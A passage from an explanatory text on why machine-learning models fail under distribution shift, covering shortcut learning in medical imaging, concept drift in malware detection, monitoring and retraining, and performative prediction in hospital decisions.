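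A second experiment gives better evidence that the shortcut does harm. Zech and colleagues took 10,000 patients from each of the two sources and varied how the pneumonia cases were split between the sources, while keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
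| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better clue, the model did better on the ordinary test and worse in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the size of the drop there is uncertain.

Building a model for a single hospital may not avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The researchers noticed the differences between the machines' images only when they went through the images by hand.

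Early models for detecting COVID-19 had an even stronger shortcut. Their developers often took all the positive X-rays from one collection and all the negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models with 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative images from NIH. They also trained models on a second dataset, in which all the images came from one region of Spain. They report that AUCs fell from about 0.99 on new images from the same dataset to between 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other one, a loss of roughly half the models' advantage over guessing.

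The researchers edited the images to find the cues. X-rays carry a marker that shows the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the collections. Moving the marker from a positive image to a negative one raised the model's estimate that the second patient had COVID-19 from about one in a million to about one in two. Almost none of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The researchers also tested other explanations for the fall in performance. Simpler models did no better in the new setting. Counting patients as positive only when a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 didn't close the gap either, so differences in what the labels meant probably didn't cause it.

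A model that passes a test at another hospital may still be using shortcuts. In both datasets, the patients' position in the image differed between positive and negative cases in a similar way, so some of the accuracy that carried over may have come from this difference.

Better data seems to help more than a better network. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that changing the architecture had a limited effect, while changing the data had a very large one. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases, which weakens the link between hospital and label. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the label in a popular public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections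 curated by medical professionals. It tested only those two cues, so the three curated collections may still contain others.

### Shortcuts in vision-language models

Training on large and varied web data doesn't remove shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* built its questions from mistakes by OpenAI's GPT-4o that a misleading cue could explain, such as answering "rainy" for a sunny scene that contains an umbrella. The researchers generated ten images with each cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 cues whose removal raised at least one model's accuracy by 30 points or more.

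This selection makes some of the scores look worse than they should. GPT-4o got only 15% of the original questions right, but 47% when it answered the same questions about the new images, which contain the same cues. Even on the new images, none of the 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored above 52%, while they scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

Further training helped more than instructions did. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score on the original questions from 16% to 25%, and telling it to watch for misleading cues raised it to 42%. Training a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family on generated images for some of the cues raised its accuracy on questions with other cues from 35% to 78%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 81% to 67%. One likely reason for the drop is that these cues are usually right. For example,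 most people with umbrellas are standing in the rain. When ordinary questions were mixed into the training, the model scored 65% on questions with other cues and 74% on ordinary ones.

### Training for the worst-off group

Another remedy changes what training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, divides the population into groups g and looks for the model whose risk in its worst group is lowest:

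min over f of [max over g of Risk(f, P_g)]

In the scanner example, the first group contains the cases in which the scanner points to the right answer, and the second contains the rest. Following the scanner gives 100% accuracy in the first group and 0% in the second. Following the shadow gives 85% in both, so Group DRO trains the model to follow the shadow.

But someone has to identify the groups. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that optimising for known groups gives no direct protection to a group left off the list, and can leave it worse off than plain training. In one experiment on detecting toxic comments, however, the methods had labels for only one identity group at a time, such as comments that mention Muslims, and Group DRO still reached 63% to 67% accuracy on the worst-performing of all the groups,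 against 48% for plain training.

Several methods try to do without group labels by concentrating on cases that an ordinary model gets wrong. Gourabathina and colleagues propose MARLA, which learns a small correction to a trained model from the cases it handles badly. They compared it with plain training and with a method that retrains only a network's last layer on rebalanced data. On chest X-rays, retraining the last layer raised accuracy in the worst group from 42% to 76%, but average accuracy fell from 89% to 79%. On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, retraining lowered worst-group accuracy from 66% to 64%. Methods meant to correct shortcuts can also greatly reduce worst-group accuracy when plain training already does well. On records of heart patients, plain training scored 93% in the worst group, while two other methods that give extra weight to difficult cases scored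 67% and 53%.

### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, and can ignore most of the input if a few cues are enough to predict the label. A generative classifier learns P(x | y), what inputs with each label look like, and chooses the label with the highest P(x | y) · P(y). For text, a language model computes the probability of the whole passage under each label. Because the model has to account for the entire input, it has to keep learning after it finds a shortcut.

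Li and colleagues tested this on five datasets, and on all five, generative classifiers were more accurate than plainly trained ones in the worst group or the new setting. In the Camelyon17 tumour task, generative classifiers raised accuracy at a new hospital from 78% to 91%. On at least two datasets they also showed effective robustness, meaning they did better on the difficult cases than their ordinary accuracy would predict. Changing only the training objective had a large effect. When both kinds of classifier used the same network to detect toxic comments, worst-group accuracy was 36% for the ordinary classifier and 61% for the generative one. Training the ordinary classifier to predict the text as well as the label made no difference.

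All of these models were trained from scratch. This puts ordinary classifiers at a disadvantage, because most developers now start from a pretrained network. The table compares Li and colleagues' results for models trained from scratch with Gourabathina and colleagues' results for pretrained models. Every figure is accuracy in the worst group, and none of the methods used group labels.

| Dataset | Plain, from scratch | Generative, from scratch | Plain, pretrained | Last layer retrained, pretrained | MARLA, pretrained |
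|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on misleading backgrounds) | 32% | 79% | 69% | 89% | 90% |
| CelebA (hair colour, linked to gender) | 51% | 69% | 58% | 74% | 83% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 53% | 61% | 63% | 64% | 72% |

The comparison is rough because the two studies use different networks. Still, pretraining alone accounts for much of the improvement on Waterbirds, and the corrections that need less computation do better than the generative classifiers on all three datasets. The generative approach also lowers accuracy in some cases, such as on CivilComments, where average accuracy falls from 91% to 80%. Li and colleagues say that running it takes an impractical amount of computation.

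Generative training also can't fix the problem in the scanner example. A perfect model of P(x | y) gives the same predictions as a perfect model of P(y | x), so it too would rely on the scanner. Generative training helps when the stable cue is the more reliable one and ordinary training fails to make full use of it. In the simulation, the generative method gave almost no weight to the shortcut after only 16 training cases. With a noisier stable feature, it did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and difficult cases.

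### Looking for relations that stay the same

If data come from several settings, a developer can look for cues whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. For example, if the scanner used predicted the label correctly 95% of the time at one hospital and 80% at another, the developer could see that this cue was not stable. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a training method that searches for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is the best possible one in every training setting.

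*Invariant Risk Minimization* tested its method on coloured digits. A digit's shape predicted its label 75% of the time in every setting, while its colour predicted the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training settings but only 10% in the test setting. Ordinary training scored about 17% in the test setting, and the invariant method scored about 67%. The method's later record is much less impressive. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that even in a simple linear model it can fail unless there are more training settings than dimensions of misleading features. Few developers have data from that many settings.

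Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared plain training with its alternatives in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Their benchmark, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each with several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained each method on all the sources but one, tested it on the one left out, and gave every method the same amount of tuning. No method beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average. Some of the progress reported earlier had apparently come from better networks and more careful tuning. However, plain training in DomainBed also learns from several sources at once, and the 12% calculation shows how much that alone can help.

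A model that uses only causes of the outcome does not necessarily carry over better, even though causal links seem more likely to hold in new settings. Smoking should raise the risk of lung cancer in every hospital, whereas the link between cancer and a billing code depends on local habits. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 prediction tasks on health, employment, education and similar subjects. For each task they picked out the features that influence the outcome, trained models in one setting and tested them in another. In every task, models that used all the available features were more accurate in both settings than models that used only the causal ones, and they lost no more accuracy in the move.

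The scanner example suggests why. Relying on the scanner works better than relying on the shadow as long as the scanner is right more than 85% of the time, so it would still be the better cue if its accuracy fell from 95% to 90%. Most non-causal cues in these 16 tasks probably weakened without reversing. In theory, causal features protect against arbitrarily large changes in everything else, but differences between states or patient groups may seldom be that large. Nastl and Hardt also had to judge which features were causes, and their datasets left some causes out. Their conclusions held when they classified the features differently, but a more complete set of causes might have done better.

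## What happens when the world changes over time?

Even a model that stays in one place can meet new conditions, as when a bank keeps the same fraud detector for years while fraud changes. *Concept drift* is a change over time in how inputs relate to the outcome. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), a survey, uses fraud to illustrate its main patterns. In sudden drift, a policy change sets off new kinds of fraud overnight. In gradual drift, fraudsters adjust their methods over months, and the model gets worse too slowly for anyone to notice at first. In recurring drift, an old pattern returns, as when fraud rises around Black Friday every year. Old data may mislead after a sudden change, but when a pattern recurs, last November's data can help a bank detect fraud this November.

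### Random splits and time-ordered splits

Shuffling the data hides drift. If a developer splits three years of cases at random, the model trains on many cases that are newer than cases in the test set, an advantage no model has in use. A time-ordered split trains the model on earlier cases and tests it on later ones. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that the two splits measure different things, and that only the time-ordered one matches deployment.

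The difference is large in malware detection, partly because malware authors change their programs to escape detectors. Most malware belongs to families of closely related programs. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware from families in its training data and 40% from new families. A random split puts members of nearly every family in both the training and test sets, so the developer measures about 95%. If half of next year's malware comes from new families, the detector will catch 67.5% of it.

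*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malicious. The random evaluation used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. The time-ordered evaluation used the 2014 apps for training and the later ones for testing. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) did the same with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. Both studies used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of malware caught). Accuracy would be a poor measure here, since a program that called every app harmless would score 90%.

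| Apps | Detector | F1, random | F1, time-ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | Drebin (linear model) | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 2014–2016 | MaMaDroid (patterns of function calls) | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 2014–2018 | Drebin | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 2014–2018 | DeepDrebin (neural network, same inputs as Drebin) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Drift may not explain the whole difference, because cross-validation also trains on several years of data instead of one. Comparing scores within the test years avoids this problem, since the model stays the same. In the longer study, Drebin averaged 0.75 in the first three months of 2015 and 0.31 in early 2017. It recovered to 0.55 in the summer of 2018, then fell to 0.14 in the last three months of that year.

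A time-ordered split can still mislead if the test set contains too much malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained and tested MaMaDroid on data that were 90% malware, its time-ordered F1 rose from 0.32 to 0.96. But a program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on that test. The malicious and harmless apps also have to come from the same period. Otherwise a model can use age as a shortcut to tell them apart, for instance by checking whether they use a recently introduced Android function.

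The split also depends on reliable dates. Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, found that the compilation date stored in a Windows program is often far from the date when the program was first seen, for both harmless and malicious programs. They tried to predict the first-seen date from the file itself, but the errors spanned a substantial part of the period the dataset covered. Researchers therefore still need outside records, but a program may exist for months before anyone submits it to a service that keeps them.

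### Results over longer periods

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained on 2013 and 2014 but held back the last month of each year for testing. These are the results for LightGBM, a standard method based on decision trees:

| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
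| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, partially recovered from 2019 to 2022, and dropped sharply again between 2023 and 2024. Malware was scarce in the data for 2017 and from 2023 onwards, which by itself lowers F1. The more worrying figure is the share of malware missed, which doesn't depend on how common malware is.

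More information about each app helps somewhat. In *McNdroid* (2026), Kamol, Lopez and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2013 only. On apps from 2018 to 2025, LightGBM had an F1 of 0.36 when it used only the apps' code and permissions. The best combination of these with data on the apps' behaviour and structure raised the F1 to 0.48.

Windows detectors may age more slowly. *AsmRAG* (2026) reports that a detector using a standard set of hand-designed features fell from an F1 of 0.948 in the summer of 2023 to 0.905 in the second half of 2024.

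It is unclear whether neural networks age better than simpler models. In the first *TESSERACT* study, a neural network had the best average over two years, but over four years it did no better than Drebin. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows detectors on programs collected five years after the training data. Detectors with hand-designed features held up well, while most of the deep networks did well only right after deployment.

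*Moirae* (2026) tested a system of AI agents that detected malicious apps without any training on older malware. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, although it missed about 23% of the malware in 2021. Over the same years, a conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% to 62%. However, if the agents' underlying models were trained on text written after 2021, they had information from later years that the conventional detector lacked.

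### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known case of a model going wrong after launch. Google started it in 2008, using people's searches to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its own figure for this share, but with a delay. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

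In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) offered two explanations for Google Flu Trends' errors. The first, "big data hubris", is the assumption that a huge dataset can replace ordinary data collection and analysis. Google had compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to match by coincidence, such as those that become popular in winter. This would have made the model weak from the start. The second, "algorithm dynamics", is a form of drift. Google kept changing its search engine, and users changed what they typed into it. Both explanations could be true, since a model that relies on coincidental matches would be especially vulnerable to changes in search habits.

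Google could have avoided the errors under either explanation, because the CDC kept publishing new figures. Lazer and colleagues found that regularly recalibrating Google's model and combining it with the CDC's older figures would have worked substantially better than using either source alone. In a later reply, they wrote that other big data projects need not have the same problems.

### Monitoring inputs and errors

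Changes in the inputs can give the earliest warning, because detecting them requires no labels. A common method finds the largest gap between each feature's cumulative distribution in a reference period and in recent data. This gap, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for ones that don't overlap. For features describing which functions in an app call which others, Kamol and colleagues found that the average gap between 2013 data and later data grew from 0.0006 to 0.14 by 2025. The developer raises an alarm when a gap is too large to be chance. Testing 2,000 features separately at the 5% level would produce about 100 alarms on average even if nothing had changed, so the threshold has to allow for the number of tests.

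The size of a change in the inputs doesn't show how much harm it does. Haque and colleagues suggested that false alarms stayed rare because harmless apps behave more consistently over time. But Kamol and colleagues, using apps from the same archive, found that the features of harmless apps drifted more than those of malware. Malware was still responsible for most of the errors. The detector may flag only what resembles the malware it was trained on, and so let anything unfamiliar pass as harmless. Monitoring the inputs also misses any change that affects only the labels.

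Monitoring the errors themselves avoids these problems but requires labels, which may come late. According to research that Pendlebury and colleagues cite, antivirus verdicts on a new app take about a year to settle. A developer who waits for settled verdicts therefore learns how well the detector was working about a year earlier.

Paying people to label apps is faster. The same research estimated that an average company could label 80 apps a day by hand. After five days the company would have 400 labeled apps, enough for a rough estimate of overall accuracy if it picks them at random. But if a tenth of apps are malicious, only about 40 of the 400 will be malware, so, by Hoeffding's inequality, its estimate of the share of malware the model misses could be off by 21 percentage points.

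### Retraining

A developer can retrain a model on a fixed schedule or wait until monitoring detects a change. Scheduled retraining can handle gradual drift even if nobody detects it, but after a sudden change the old model stays in use until the next scheduled date. Retraining in response to an alarm can be quicker, provided the monitoring catches the change.

Either way, the developer has to decide how much old data to keep. Suppose a model trained on one month of data loses 16 percentage points of accuracy because it has too few cases, and this loss shrinks with the square root of the number of months. Suppose also that each month in the training window costs 1 point because the data are out of date. For a window of m months:

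total loss = 16/√m + m

The loss is 17 points with one month of data, 12 with four months and 20 with sixteen. Four months is the best window here, but if the world changed eight times more slowly, the best would be sixteen months. In practice the developer doesn't know the rate of change, so has to try several windows on past data, in time order.

Labeling is usually the main cost of retraining. In *active learning*, the developer labels only the cases that should help most, often those the model is least sure about. Pendlebury and colleagues simulated monthly retraining over 2015 and 2016. The results below are average monthly F1 scores.

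| Apps labelled each month | Total labelled | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Least certain 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Least certain 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Least certain 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave Drebin more than half of the improvement it got from labelling all of them. Even with every app labelled, both detectors stayed below their cross-validation scores of 0.91 and 0.83. The simulation was also easier than real use, because its verdicts had already settled, while a company retraining every month would have to use verdicts that might still change.

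The researchers also had the detectors set aside apps they classified with low confidence. This raised Drebin's average to 0.72 without any new labels, but left 10,283 apps for someone to inspect. The same change lowered MaMaDroid's average to 0.28.

Over a longer period, retraining slows the decline but does not stop it. Kamol and colleagues tested two adaptation methods with 400 newly labelled apps a month. Using code and permissions, the better method had an F1 of 0.96 in 2014, 0.87 in 2016–2017 and 0.71 from 2018 to 2025. The other method fell to 0.21.

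### Guarantees for data in any order

Online methods update the model after every labelled case, and some come with guarantees that assume nothing about how the world changes. The usual guarantee concerns *regret*, the method's total loss minus the total loss of the best single rule in a class H, chosen in hindsight:

Regret = Σ ℓ(fₜ(xₜ), yₜ) − min over f in H of Σ ℓ(f(xₜ), yₜ)

Here fₜ is the rule the method uses on case t, and the sums run over all T cases. One standard method gives each of k rules a weight, reduces a rule's weight whenever it is wrong, and picks a rule at random in proportion to the weights. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the weights change at a suitable rate, its expected regret is at most √(T ln k / 2). With 100 rules and 10,000 cases, this bound is about 152 extra errors, or 1.5 percentage points. It holds for any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an opponent,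 as long as the opponent can't foresee the random choices.

But low regret doesn't mean low error. Suppose every cat becomes a dog halfway through the sequence, and H contains only the old rule and the new one. Each rule is wrong half the time. A method that tosses a coin is also wrong half the time on average, so its expected regret is zero. Stronger bounds compare the method with a sequence of rules that may switch a few times. These bounds get looser as the number of switches grows, so they guarantee little when the world changes constantly. The standard bounds also assume that each label arrives before the next prediction, which is far from true of malware.

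*Conformal prediction* guarantees something else. It gives a set of possible labels and aims for the set to include the right one in, say, 90% of cases. The ordinary version requires past and future cases to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed this condition by adjusting the method after every case:

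αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

The target miss rate is α, here 10%, and missₜ is 1 if the set left out the right label and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts. A miss lowers αₜ, which makes the next sets larger, while a run of correct sets slowly makes them smaller. If αₜ falls below 0, the set includes every label and can't miss. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and has to miss. So αₜ always stays close to the range from 0 to 1, and adding up all the steps shows that the average miss rate can't end up far from the target:

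|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With α₁ = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and 10,000 cases, the sets include the right label between 89.1% and 90.9% of the time, whatever the data.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the ordinary one because it holds only on average over the whole stream. If a tenth of apps are malicious, sets that were right about every harmless app and wrong about every malicious one would meet the 90% target exactly. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adjusts the step size over time and bounds the regret over shorter stretches. This limits how long the sets can perform badly, but it doesn't protect any particular kind of case, such as malicious apps.

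Safety records can hide failures in the same way. The driverless taxi company Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles of driving up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and that such incidents had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents in May. Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets, and the state's restriction will remain until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. A closure can change overnight where it is safe to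 drive, but closures probably account for few of the miles in the average. Waymo also says that nobody was hurt, so these failures wouldn't appear in an injury record.

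## When does acting on a prediction make it wrong?

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s study of whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. The models predicted each patient's chance of dying. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate system that produced readable rules learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it.

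In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma did have a below-average death rate. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and Caruana and colleagues credit that care for the low rate. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Nobody tested either explanation with an experiment, but if either is right, a doctor who sent asthma patients home because of their low predicted risk would withhold the prompt or intensive care that made their risk low.

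An ordinary test set could not have revealed the problem, because the patients in it had received the same care. The researchers noticed it only because they could read the rule. They assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern, which they knew several ways to correct. But they couldn't tell what other such patterns the networks contained, so they used logistic regression instead. Their caution seems justified. About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate but still readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the original study. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly because they too had received earlier or more aggressive care.

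Whether such a model is wrong depends on its use. Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to guide treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients who get the usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care.

### A model that changes its own data

A model that is accurate on its training data can become wrong when people act on its predictions. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients with pneumonia die if they get intensive care and 20% die if they stay at home. A hospital admits anyone whose predicted risk of death is above 10%, and admitted asthma patients go to intensive care. A model trained on records from when these patients got intensive care predicts a risk of 5%, so the hospital sends them home, and 20% of them die. After retraining on the new records,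 the model predicts 20%, so the hospital admits them again and their death rate returns to 5%. The next retraining lowers the prediction to 5%, and the hospital sends them home again.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo and colleagues use performative risk, Risk(f, D(f)), to define two ways for a model to be the best available:

f is stable if Risk(f, D(f)) ≤ Risk(g, D(f)) for every alternative g

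f is optimal if Risk(f, D(f)) ≤ Risk(g, D(g)) for every alternative g

A stable model is the best one for the population it produces, so retraining it on data from that population leaves it unchanged. A developer can check for stability using data collected while the model is in use. An optimal model has the lowest risk when every model is judged on the population it would produce. Checking for optimality is much harder, because data collected under one model don't show how people would respond to another. In the hospital example, no single prediction is stable, because any prediction up to 10% leads to a death rate of 20% and any higher prediction leads to a death rate of 5%.

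### When retraining settles down

Retraining can also converge. Suppose a model forecasts a price, and people's reactions to a forecast of θ make the average price 10 + εθ, where ε measures the strength of the feedback. If ε is positive, a high forecast raises the price, perhaps because people rush to buy. If it is negative, a high forecast lowers the price, so the forecast tends to be self-defeating, as when a prediction of heavy traffic keeps drivers off a road. The developer first trains the model on data from before any forecast, when the average was 10, then retrains it repeatedly, each time predicting the latest average.

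| ε | Successive forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Approaches 20 |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Approaches 6.67 |
| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0 | Alternates forever |
| 1.5 | 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | Grows without limit |

The stable forecast solves θ = 10 + εθ, which gives θ = 10/(1 − ε). Each round of retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from this value by ε. With ε = 0.5, the stable forecast is 20, and the distance shrinks from 10 to 5 to 2.5. With ε = 1.5, a stable forecast still exists at −20, but retraining moves the forecast away from it.

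Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version for models with many parameters. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the population can move, in Wasserstein distance, for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The minimum curvature of the loss, γ, measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the price example with squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that the feedback strength is below 1. The condition is sufficient, but some models that violate it will still settle. If any of the assumptions is dropped, retraining never converges in some cases.

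Many real decisions violate the condition because they use a cut-off. A tiny change in a score near the cut-off can completely change what happens to a person, so no limit on ε holds. The hospital's 10% rule is one example. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes another, in which school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed cut-off.

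The best retraining schedule also depends on the strength of the feedback. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, report that when feedback is weak, releasing a new model after every case works about as well as it does in an unchanging world, but when feedback is stronger, collecting more data between releases is faster.

### Stable models can be poor models

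In the price example, the stable forecast is also optimal, provided that the price varies equally around its average whatever the forecast. This isn't true in general. Suppose a video site displays a video more prominently the likelier it thinks a visitor is to watch it. If the site predicts a probability p, the true probability becomes 0.6 + 0.2p. The only stable prediction is 75%, which is exactly right and has an expected squared error of 0.1875. A prediction of 83.3% is too high, since the true probability becomes only 76.7%, but its expected squared error is lower, at 0.1833. This is the optimal prediction. It makes visitors more likely to watch, and their behaviour is then easier to predict. (The numbers come from a coin-tossing example that Perdomo and colleagues use.)

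Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two effects, which they call learning and steering. If visitors kept behaving as they did under the stable prediction, raising the prediction to 83.3% would increase the error by 0.0069, but the change in their behaviour reduces it by 0.0111. So a site can improve its accuracy by influencing its visitors, without knowing any more about them. A lender can do the same, because high interest rates make borrowers more likely to default. If it charged risky borrowers enough, it could make nearly all of them default, as it had predicted.

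For suitable losses, Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to ε, so the two are close when feedback is weak. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal when feedback is stronger. They identify conditions under which a developer can minimise performative risk directly.

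Economists discussed a similar problem long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people would react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that some published forecast will come true as long as the outcome responds to forecasts without sudden jumps. If both the forecast and the outcome lie between 0 and 1, a continuous curve of one against the other must meet the diagonal where they are equal. Perdomo's 2025 paper allows for jumps by letting the forecaster choose at random between predictions. It shows how to find forecasts that match outcomes on average, even within many groups, provided the forecasts influence only the outcomes and not the model's inputs.

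Such forecasts can still be very poor. In one of Perdomo's examples, the true probability is one percentage point above any prediction up to 50% and one point below any higher prediction. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more is right on average, but has a squared error of about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. Always predicting 0% would have an error of 0.01.

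The same method would be dangerous in the hospital example. Suppose the model randomly gives a third of asthma patients a risk just below 10% and the rest a risk just above it. Those below 10% stay at home. The overall death rate is then 10%, which matches the predictions but is twice what it would be if the hospital had admitted all of them.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

Whether acting on a prediction makes it wrong depends largely on who gets help. In the hospital example, patients predicted to do well lose care and do worse than predicted. If patients predicted to do poorly lose care instead, their results get worse, in line with the prediction, so the model can seem to be working well.

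van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, because of its side effects. A model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and the centre treats only the patients it expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients who would have benefited most.

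With illustrative numbers, and equal numbers of patients with each kind of tumour, the results might look like this:

| Policy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survival, all | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

The AUC rises because the policy has made the two groups easier to tell apart. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that when a centre treats only patients with good predicted outcomes, and the treatment helps both groups or at least harms neither, the AUC can't fall after the model comes into use. They assume that the centre previously treated either everyone or no one. The result holds however good or bad the model was beforehand. In their simulations, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1, even though the treatment effects weren't extreme.

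Checking calibration, which compares predicted probabilities with how often the outcome occurs, would reveal that something had changed. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and now only 20% survive. But if the centre responds by retraining the model, the new one will predict 20% and make the decision to withhold treatment look even more reasonable. van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it for treatment decisions, then it has been useless, because it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

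Retraining can make such a mistake permanent. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a 9% chance to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They die without ECMO, so the retrained model gives such patients a 0% chance. If ECMO later improves, the hospital has no new cases among these patients that could show it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would slow the fall in predicted survival, but it leaves less data to learn from, and in this example the remaining data would all be old. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* notes that even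 if a patient would have died with treatment, acting on the prediction prevents doctors from learning whether it was right.

A successful model can instead look like a failure because people act on its warnings and prevent what it predicted. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, so that staff can give fluids and a steroid in time. Suppose it estimates a 40% risk for each of 100 patients, and treatment halves that risk. About 20 will develop low blood pressure instead of 40, so the model will seem to have exaggerated the danger. If the hospital retrains it without accounting for treatment, the risk scores will fall, and if staff then stop responding, cases will rise again. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) explains that scores predicting long-term unemployment can have a similar effect, because employment offices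 use them to assign people to training that may get them back to work sooner.

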